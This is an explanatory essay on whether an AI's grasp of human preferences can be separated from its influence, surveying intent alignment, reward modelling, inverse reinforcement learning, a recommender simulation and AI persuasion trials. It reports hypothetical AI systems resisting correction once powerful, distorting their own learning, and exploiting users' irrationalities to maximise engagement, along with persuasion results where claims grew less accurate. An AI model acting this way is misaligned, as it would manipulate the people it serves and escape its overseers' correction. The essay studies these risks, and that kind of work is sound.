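# Can an AI's understanding of human preferences be separated from its power over the future?

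## What understanding preferences and gaining influence mean

An AI system that serves people needs some picture of what they want. Its developers can specify a few goals directly, but the system has to infer most of what a user cares about by generalising from instructions, ratings, corrections and records of past choices. Any part of a system that predicts what people want, approve of, think or do is called a human model. The system also has some influence over the world, because people follow its advice, run its code and increasingly let it spend their money. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend, care how understanding and influence relate, because a good picture of what someone wants also helps a system predict and persuade that person. Developers could have a system learn what people want before it has much power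 to override them, unless every gain in understanding also brings influence.

An assistant that manages a person's savings needs both abilities. It has to learn when the client will need the money, how much loss they can tolerate, and whether they would refuse to own a tobacco company. It also has to learn how prices move and how banks and other traders behave. Some facts are relevant to both abilities. For example, knowing whether the client will panic and sell when the market falls by a fifth helps in choosing a suitable portfolio, but it could also help a dishonest broker take advantage of the client.

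Products are moving towards this. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users link their financial accounts and add context, such as a plan to buy a car next year. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says more than 200 million people already ask ChatGPT finance questions each month. The Next Web also reported that ChatGPT could read balances, transactions and debts but could not change the accounts. In November 2026, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's agents will make purchases for the user through a Wallet feature.

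Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, measured how well an AI adviser learns what a client wants, and what happens when it fails. They recruited 64 people through a university and gave each a short narrative that contained an invented investor's three investment preferences. The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, which was a small model even in late 2024, when the study took place. It interviewed each participant and then discussed four stocks, which the participant ranked. A financial expert had already scored the stocks against the three preferences, so the researchers could check what the adviser had learned and how well the participant chose.

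The adviser captured 70% of the preferences on average, against 85% for a human expert who ran the same interview. It captured only 53% for the risk-taking investor, barely better than guessing. When the adviser had no information about the client, the participants' stock rankings had a correlation of 0.11 with the expert's (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). The correlation was 0.48 when the adviser used an interview that had captured more than half of the preferences, and −0.23 when the interview had captured half or fewer. Takayanagi and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as a sign that the adviser steered people towards the wrong stocks. They may be right, but some interviews failed because participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and those participants would probably have ranked stocks badly whoever advised them.

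Participants gave nearly the same ratings to an adviser that had information about their preferences and to one that did not. They were more willing to use an adviser with an extroverted persona than one with a conscientious persona (5.46 against 4.88 on a seven-point scale). Their rankings agreed less with the expert's when the adviser was extroverted (0.12 against 0.26), though with about thirty people this gap could be noise. The persona instructions contained nothing about the client, so the adviser became more acceptable to people, a modest form of influence, without understanding them any better.

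### What people say, do and would want

Takayanagi and colleagues could check answers against the investors' preferences because they had written those preferences themselves. A real client's preferences aren't specified in advance, and "what the client wants" can mean several things. Stated preferences are what a person says they want. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT to keep a minimum amount in a checking account. Revealed preferences are what the person's behaviour implies. The same user's transactions might show the balance falling below that minimum every month. Preferences on reflection are what the person would want after informed and careful thought. If someone explained overdraft fees and the return on a savings account, the user might choose a third figure.

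In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel notes that a system taking instructions literally can do what people asked for but not what they wanted, as in the story of King Midas. A system that acts on the intention behind an instruction does better, but it may need a very full model of human language, culture and institutions. So an AI needs a fair amount of understanding even to follow instructions well.

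A system can observe people's behaviour, but behaviour covers only the choices they have faced. A client who has never lived through a crash has revealed little about how they would want an adviser to handle one. People also choose things that harm them, sometimes want to harm others, and can learn to want less because they have never had more. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* takes that last point from the economist Amartya Sen. A later work, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), applies the same worry to clicks, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice.

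Gabriel uses "informed preferences" to mean those a person would have if they were rational and had the facts. They avoid many of these errors, but nobody can observe them directly. A designer therefore has to apply some corrective filter to people's observed behaviour, and somebody has to choose that filter. A well-informed person can also still want something cruel.

In the discussion under his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished preferences as elicited from preferences on reflection. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had accused him of using "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that a design was safe and broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Another commenter, riceissa, then counted six senses in which a preference could be short or long. Christiano answered that a preference's time horizon is separate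 from the amount of reflection behind it. For example, a client's wish to stay in control of their money concerns the near future, but the client may be unable to tell whether they are in control. An assistant serving that wish would therefore have to go by more than the client's current opinion. Christiano also allowed that reflection could go wrong, for instance by making a person more selfish, with values opposed to the ones they started with.

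These distinctions affect which ability "understanding preferences" refers to. A system could forecast a client's next purchase very accurately, which is most of what a salesman needs, and still be unable to predict whether the client would endorse that purchase after thinking it over.

### Influence, and the kind that keeps

Influence, or power, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, and suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that serves its goals, whatever they are. He therefore expects capable planners with very different aims to want some of the same things, such as resources, better technology and their own continued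 operation.

Flexible influence is influence that its holder can later use for many different goals. It includes money, knowledge and security. Cash, for example, is useful to a client whether they want to buy a particular house, would rather retire early, or haven't decided, while a non-refundable deposit on that house is useful only if they want the house. It also matters who holds the influence. An assistant that makes a client richer gives the client more options, but if it can move the money without asking, it gains options too.

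A system can learn to gather influence without learning anything about people. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned reward for touching an object, but both learned strategies that depended on getting control of the blocks and ramps.

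### Motive is a third thing

An assistant could understand a client very well, have full control of the client's account, and use both to enrich the company that made it. Understanding and influence are both separate from what the system is trying to do. In 2018 Christiano proposed a definition of alignment that covers only that aim. Under this definition, an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is usually called intent alignment.

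In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the trip as aligned because he intends "A wants what H wants" in the sense that philosophers of language call *de dicto*, meaning that A aims at whatever H wants, whatever that turns out to be. A would fail on the *de re* reading, which requires A to aim at the particular thing that H in fact wants, here oranges. Carlsmith describes the converse case, in which an agent that simply wants to maximise apples works for someone who wants the same. This agent is not intent-aligned, because it has no hypothesis about what its operator wants and would keep maximising apples if the operator switched to oranges.

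An assistant that learned everything about H would therefore be a better assistant but no more aligned. Carlsmith similarly argues that a system that loses money because it misjudged a stock has a competence problem, while one that was never trying to make its owner money has a problem with its objectives. He adds that a financial manager need not know a client's politics or taste in romantic partners. Christiano notes, however, that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H at all, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with H. He also expects an aligned assistant to judge when to ask H a question by weighing the importance of the decision against its own confidence and the nuisance of asking, which takes some knowledge of H.

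Christiano's definition separates motive from competence. Understanding preferences and gaining influence both count as competence, so the definition leaves open how the two are related.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, welcomed the split. He argued that people can try to help someone without being able to define that person's good, and that a well-meaning but slightly incompetent helper tends to make small mistakes, whereas a machine optimising for a slightly wrong formal goal can cause very bad outcomes. Dai accepted most of this, but objected that the split moved problems he considered urgent into "competence", which suggested they could wait. The problems he had in mind were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He thought good motives would not be enough, because a well-meaning AI might give people new powers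 faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or produce, at their own request, philosophical arguments that were persuasive but wrong.

Christiano conceded that a definition should not quietly settle priorities, and regretted calling the excluded problems less urgent while defining his term. He still thought the problems were different enough to study separately, and gave the problem of AI's motives higher priority. He put the chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within twenty "subjective years" at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the future's value, an expected loss of roughly 0.3% a year. He thought work on value drift was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective. Dai thought misalignment and value drift were comparable dangers and put each above 20%, given superhuman AI on that timescale. Neither could support his estimates with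 premises the other had to accept.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He was less hopeful about defending against manipulation, which takes great competence, but he thought that problem was further off. Dai answered that realising one should help is much easier than helping, and that nobody can say what counts as irreversible without some idea of what matters. If an AI is uncertain enough about a person's values, almost anything it does might sacrifice something important.

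Dai's point holds in general, but the savings account example suggests a limit to it. A manager who does not yet know what a client wants can keep the money in cash or something close to it, because cash is useful for most of the goals the client might have. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends this idea to humanity's influence over the long-run future. However, holding cash does not protect the client from being persuaded by another system to give it away, which was the other part of Dai's worry.

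### Three senses of "separate"

Whether understanding and influence can be separated is three questions. The conceptual question is whether they are different abilities, so that a system could in principle have a lot of one and little of the other. The developmental question is whether a system that gains one in practice, through training or use, also gains the other. The engineering question is whether a builder can supply one and verify that the other is absent.

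Even if the answer to the conceptual question is yes, the developmental and engineering questions remain open. Carlsmith gives two reasons for doubt about development. A sophisticated system that receives one kind of information may infer another, strategically important kind that nobody foresaw, and hard optimisation on a task as passive as predicting text could produce internal planning that its designers never asked for. He adds that the designers might be unable to tell whether this had happened, which is the engineering difficulty. The finance feature in ChatGPT shows that permissions are much easier to restrict than abilities. OpenAI could use an access setting to prevent the model from changing a user's accounts, but no such setting removes whatever skill the model has at persuading the user to make the change.

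The conceptual question can be answered with examples.

| Understanding of people | Influence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose model of the world ends at the edge of the board |
| Low | High, in one field | AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins |
| High | Low | A reward model, which scores an AI's outputs by how much it predicts people will prefer them |
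| High | High | A capable assistant with a long record of its user's choices and authority to spend the user's money |

AlphaFold only partly fits its row. Biologists with many different aims can use its predictions, but the program pursues no aims and controls no resources, so any influence it creates belongs to its users. Carlsmith nonetheless lists scientific research, along with engineering, hacking, strategy and persuasion, among the tasks that confer significant power when a system performs them at an advanced level. A much broader system of AlphaFold's kind would fit the row fully, and it would not learn much about what anyone wants from protein chemistry alone.

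The reward model has little influence if it only predicts human approval. But developers normally use it to train a text generator towards higher scores, and its predictions about what people like then affect what those people read.

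## What a system learns about people when it learns their preferences

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and developers train the model to predict those picks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a method, usually called RLHF, that has three steps: developers train a language model to follow requests, fit a reward model to people's comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF was behind the success of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process.

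The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has an underlying strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a saver asks whether to sell after the market has fallen by a fifth. Answer A explains the costs of selling and scores 2. Answer B tells the saver to sell everything and scores 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

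The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty over all comparisons.

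Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so a score of 2 need not mean "twice as good" as a score of 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limits. The basic Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent ties, ignores which alternatives were on offer, and combines helpfulness, safety and accuracy into one number. It also assumes that preferences are transitive. If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the formula predicts that 88% of raters will prefer A to C, even if most of them prefer C.

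Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that a longer answer is more likely to contain what the rater wanted. Raters might also mistake length for quality. The raters' comparisons look the same either way, so a model trained on them learns to predict what raters choose without learning which of their choices were mistakes.

### Working back from behaviour

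People leave a much larger record of what they do than of which chatbot answers they like. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer people's preferences from their actions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists and computer scientists separately developed nearly the same mathematics for this.

The observer starts out knowing the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. The observer does not know the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. Any candidate reward function implies a value Q(s,a) for taking action a in situation s, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow.

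A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q, so one slip would be enough to rule out the correct reward function. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational:

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ), with the sum running over every available action b

The parameter σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best action, and when σ is very large, they choose almost at random. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores of Q/σ. Both methods therefore make the same assumption about human error, that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, and more reliably when the difference is large. Economists often interpret the noise differently, assuming that the person does choose the best action but for reasons the observer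 can't see, such as a hospital bill that forces a client to sell.

To fit the model, the observer proposes a reward function, works out how probable it makes the recorded actions, and adjusts it to make those actions as probable as possible. Google researchers did this with 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps, fitting a model with 360 million parameters to travellers' trade-offs between factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The recommended routes improved by 16–24% on the researchers' measure of quality. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of the method.

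Suppose a client sells in seven market crashes out of ten. The formula implies that selling is worth 0.85σ more to the client than holding, since the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85. An observer can infer only differences of this kind from behaviour, and many reward functions produce the same differences. The observer could set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. As Rawat and Rust point out, this reward function fits any behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why the person acts that way.

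Researchers have to add assumptions to narrow the options. They might assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions, or that the reward for one action in each situation is already known. They can also observe the same person in two sufficiently different environments, which can determine the rewards up to a constant.

The choice between reward functions matters when circumstances change, because two functions that fit today's behaviour equally well can give different predictions about a new situation. Rawat and Rust use the example of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. Those taxes had varied so little that past sales could not show how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists instead estimated what car owners wanted and simulated tax rates that Denmark had never tried. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol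 could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Knowledge of preferences can therefore help predict how people will react to an untried intervention, which would be as useful to someone planning a manipulation as it is to a finance ministry.

### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational that person is. They described a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner p, which is the process, including its biases, that turns those preferences into behaviour. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R) = π, which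 specifies what the person does in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

The table gives four explanations for why a client might sell when the market falls and hold when it rises. Each predicts this behaviour perfectly.

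| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful adviser would do in a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for selling in a fall or holding in a rise, otherwise 0 | Sell |
| Picks the highest reward in a rise, but panics and picks the lowest in a fall | 1 for holding, 0 for selling | Hold |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for selling in a fall or holding in a rise, otherwise 0 | Hold |
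| Behaves this way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything, since the client wants nothing |

Nothing in the client's behaviour supports the judgement most people would make, that the panicking client is believable and the client who always acts against their own wishes is absurd. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also cite a result showing how badly a system could do without knowing the person's reward function. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half as much as the worst system could.

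Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any planner and reward function that together fit the person's behavior must contain enough information to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd explanations in the table are nearly that simple, because a programmer who had the policy could construct any of them with a few extra lines of code. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

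They also argue that a believable explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every human bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This claim is a conjecture backed by examples, and all the simplicity results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the sign-reversal result doesn't depend on the conjecture and is damaging enough by itself.

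An observer can escape the problem by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is one. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, for example that someone red in the face and shouting is angry and isn't enjoying it. Other normative assumptions concern which of a person's conflicting preferences should take priority, or how to extend their preferences to situations they have never faced.

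A wrong assumption about how people choose can do harm. If the client who sold in seven crashes out of ten was panicking, a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the client values selling and will help them do more of it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises two theoretical results from later work on this problem. The first is that an incorrect model of human behaviour almost always leads to incorrect reward functions. The second is that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences.

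Researchers have responded by modelling particular kinds of error or by learning about error from data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who chooses badly at first because they are still finding out what they like, and who improves with experience. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a system on examples of behaviour with known reward functions, so that it learns to infer the reward function directly from behaviour. Their system performed close to the ceiling on an existing test that involved suboptimal behaviour. However, it needs new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and somebody has to supply the correct rewards for those examples. Supplying them is feasible for a robot arm reaching for a target, but much harder for a person choosing a career, because that person's rewards are what the researchers wanted to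 find out.

With enough data, a system can learn to predict people by watching them, but to learn their preferences it also needs assumptions or labels that somebody has to provide.

### From preferences to power

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that this connection is also dangerous, because learning what people want would give an AI potential power over them. They define an aligned AI as one that aims to maximise R for all humans, which requires it to know R. Because R, p and π are connected, learning all or part of R or p reveals much of the human policy π. An AI that knows π can predict how people will react to whatever it does, and can therefore manipulate them more effectively.

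The human policy is useful to a manipulator because it covers every situation, including ones the manipulator might create. A complete description of the client's policy would include what they do after reading a frightening message at two in the morning. Later experiments on persuasion test how useful a partial description is in practice.

Gorman and Armstrong express the relationship between the three quantities as:

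H(R,p) > H(π)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty or, equivalently, how much someone would learn by finding out the answer. The inequality holds because the reward function R and the planner p together determine the policy π, but many pairs of R and p can produce the same π. It doesn't show how much someone could work out about π from R alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that they could work out nothing without an assumption about the planner, because every reward function is compatible with every policy.

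The step from knowing people's preferences to having power therefore assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. That is often true. Someone who knows that a client objects to tobacco companies can predict that the client will refuse tobacco shares. But someone who knows only that the client wants long-term growth would wrongly expect them to hold their shares during a crash. Knowledge of preferences predicts behaviour least well when people don't act sensibly, which is also when they are easiest to exploit.

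If a constrained AI is pursuing goals of its own, Gorman and Armstrong think it is safer for the AI to know people's preferences than their full policy, and worst for it to know only their irrationalities. An AI that knows only what people want has to offer them a decent trade to get what it wants, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can't offer anything they value, so it has to exploit them. Armstrong (2022) adds that the preferences should be labelled as preferences, in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*.

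The labels are the difficult part, because inferring preferences from behaviour usually requires a model of people's errors, which is the knowledge Gorman and Armstrong would most like to withhold. Schwarzer and colleagues' method comes closer to what Gorman and Armstrong recommend, because it never builds an explicit model of error. But a network that can infer people's goals despite their mistakes must contain some information about those mistakes, and it may be possible to extract it.

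### The recommender simulation

Gorman and Armstrong illustrated their argument with a simulated video service. Each day the service generated 1,000 videos at random and recommended one to a user. Every video had five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to irrationalities, such as the use of cliff-hangers. Each user had ten matching numbers, which represented what they enjoyed and which tricks worked on them. All the numbers were between 0 and 1.

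Let D be the distance between the user and the video on the five preference features, and E the distance on the five irrationality features. The probability that the user watched the whole video was:

P(watches in full) = exp(−D² − E²)

The user benefited only from the match with their preferences:

User's reward for watching = 10 − 100D²

A reward of zero represented whatever else the user would have done with the time, so watching was worthwhile only if D² was below 0.1.

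Under these formulas, a recommender can get more completed views by showing videos that are bad for the user. A video with D² = 0.05 and E² = 0.7 is worth +5 to the user, who has a 47% chance of finishing it. A video with D² = 0.15 and E² = 0.1 is worth −5, but the user has a 78% chance of finishing it. A recommender that maximizes completed views will choose the second video.

Four of the five recommenders had that goal and received a reward of 1 for each video watched in full. They differed in what they knew about the user at the start. To estimate what it didn't know, a recommender generated a thousand possible users and gave more weight to those who fitted the viewing record so far. It then chose the video with the highest estimated chance of being watched in full. The fifth recommender, which was aligned, always chose the video that best matched the user's preferences. Gorman and Armstrong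 averaged the results over 150 users.

| What the recommender knew at the start | Videos watched in full | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative, between the two partly informed systems |
| Preferences only | Between the uninformed and omniscient systems | Least harmful at first, then worse |
| Irrationalities only | The same as with preferences only | Most harmful at first, then better |
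| Both (omniscient) | About 77% | About −2.4 throughout |
| Aligned | About 46% | About +3 |

In the simulation, knowing users' preferences (D) and knowing their irrationalities (E) were equally useful for getting videos watched. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that this follows from the design, because D and E enter the viewing formula in the same way. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about which kind of knowledge gives more influence over real people. The finding that knowledge of irrationalities is more harmful also follows from the design, because the user's reward formula includes D but not E.

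The difference between the two kinds of knowledge also fades with time. The recommender that started out knowing the user's preferences gradually inferred their irrationalities from what they watched, and the one that started out knowing the irrationalities inferred the preferences. Both came to behave like the omniscient system, as did the one that started out knowing neither. Withholding information about users' weaknesses protected them only until the system had observed them for long enough.

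The recommender's goal made the lasting difference. The aligned and omniscient systems both had full knowledge of the user's preferences, but the aligned system's users gained about 3 while the omniscient system's users lost about 2.4. This is clearer evidence that the goal matters than that Gorman and Armstrong's ranking of types of knowledge is correct.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. If the constant in the user's reward formula had been 15 instead of 10, users of the omniscient system would also have come out ahead, though still behind users of the aligned one. The simulated users couldn't grow suspicious or leave, and the recommender's power extended only to the next video. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment on a real recommender in which some clicks came from people struggling to find what they wanted. A system rewarded for clicks would have encouraged that struggle.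 This supports the claim that maximising engagement can harm users, but it doesn't show that learning preferences caused the harm.

Knowledge of preferences can also protect people, which the simulation leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves those preferences badly. On this account, an informative advert helps someone get what they want, while a manipulative one gets them to buy something they didn't want. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of R. A system that could only predict purchases would count both adverts as successes.

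### The problem of order

If an AI must understand people before it can be aligned, and that understanding makes it powerful, it may become powerful before it is aligned. Gorman and Armstrong describe how this could happen during development. Programmers could not write down all the normative assumptions in advance, so they would have to try some, let the AI learn from human behaviour, see what it did and revise them. Meanwhile, the AI would be learning the human policy while its model of human preferences was still incomplete or wrong. If it became powerful enough then, it might try to prevent further corrections. Armstrong and colleagues have also shown that systems which learn a goal while pursuing it can have an incentive to distort the learning.

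Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this order more likely. An AI can learn the human policy from observation alone, but it also needs normative assumptions to learn preferences. In Gorman and Armstrong's worst case, people's irrationalities are easy to exploit, policy is easy to deduce from preferences, and preferences are hard to deduce from policy. The theorem establishes the last of these conditions for any system without normative assumptions. RLHF follows a similar order, since developers train a language model on large amounts of human writing before they fit a reward model to people's comparisons.

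The change could also be sudden. Gorman and Armstrong ran a version of their simulation in which the recommender learned one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, each time the user rejected a video. This recommender started at the level of the uninformed one and soon overtook both partly informed ones. They worry that a real system could hold a lot of data about people without connecting it to the world, then become much more influential once it did. The simulation shows only what would follow from such a change, because its rule for revealing the numbers gave the recommender the insight directly.

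How serious the problem is depends partly on what alignment requires. Under Gorman and Armstrong's definition, an AI that is still learning human preferences is not yet aligned. It could still meet Christiano's definition, which concerns only motive. This requires only enough understanding to communicate with its operator, far less than a complete account of human preferences and possibly less than an AI would need to manipulate people on a large scale. But developers would still have to give the AI that motive, and Christiano's definition doesn't explain how.

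Developers could also try to increase the two abilities together in small steps, using each gain in understanding to improve the system's goals before allowing the next step. Children develop in a similar way, learning what the people around them want long before they can overpower them. The approach depends on the system's goals surviving each increase in ability, since the slightly wrong goals that worried Shah would do more damage in a more capable system. Developers would also need to know how much the system already understands about people, which is hard to tell if most of that knowledge came from data they collected for another purpose.

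## Whether a better model of a person gives more power over that person

Persuasion experiments with real people can measure how much influence an AI gains from knowledge of a person, which Gorman and Armstrong's recommender simulation could not show. Researchers have an AI argue with participants, give it information about only some of them, and compare how far the two groups change their minds. An AI may persuade someone through knowledge of that person, knowledge of how people in general react, or greater knowledge of the subject.

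Early trials gave conflicting results on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, describe a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote political messages with and without details about the reader, and the details made no significant difference. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reported that ChatGPT's messages about marketing, politics and health influenced people more when it matched them to traits such as personality or political orientation.

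### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, made the comparison in live debates. They recruited 900 people in the United States and ran 600 ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

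Salvi and colleagues used debates between two humans without personal data as their baseline. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%. This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but either difference could easily be chance.

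The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Some later work, including *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), treats it as the effect of the data alone. Measuring that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The 2025 article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). Converted in the same way as before, this estimate implies that GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. The trial was too small to tell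 whether personal data helps a lot or not at all.

### A larger trial

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could detect much smaller effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. On average, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points.

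The researchers used personal information in three ways. They put each participant's initial opinion and explanation of it into the model's prompt. They trained models on past conversations labelled with these answers and nine further facts about each person, such as age and party. They also used all this information in a reward model that chose between possible replies. On average, the three methods added 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the AI's usual effect, and none added more than one point.

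The table compares this with the other changes they tested. Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change to the AI | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
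| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information about the individual | 0.43 |

The reward model in the table is itself a model of people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. It made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. In this trial, knowing how people in general respond to arguments gave the AI more influence, even though information about the individual added little. The commercial models gained less from the reward model, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

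Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than a bare instruction to "Be as persuasive as you can". Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claims also became less accurate as their number grew. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

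### Why the results on personal data differ

After the correction, the two trials conflict much less than they seemed to. Salvi and colleagues' confidence interval includes small benefits like those the larger trial found. If the effect was larger in the debates, the amount of personal data can't explain it, because the AI in the larger trial had more, including people's own reasons for their opinions.

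The length of the AI's replies might explain why personal data mattered more in Salvi and colleagues' trial than in the larger one. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it could make only a few points, and which ones it made mattered more. They found no difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without personal data, and suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. The models in the larger trial could make many more arguments, so at least one was likely to appeal to the participant even without personal data. If this is right, an AI that can say a great deal needs to know less about a person to persuade them. An experiment that varied both the length of replies and the personal data could test this.

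An AI given no information about a person in advance still learns about them as they talk. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and some of that gain may come from answering the person's own objections. Their 0.43-point figure is the added persuasion from giving the AI extra information about people who were already telling it what they thought.

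Other evidence on personalisation is limited and mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A persuader with a poor model of someone may therefore do better to ignore that model. Similarly, Takayanagi and colleagues' financial adviser did more harm after a failed interview than with no interview.

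Most of the large trials concern public policy, where the same facts are relevant to everyone. Knowledge of the individual may matter more for a decision like whether to sell a house, which depends on the person's income, family and plans, and the political trials can't rule this out.

### AI against expert persuaders

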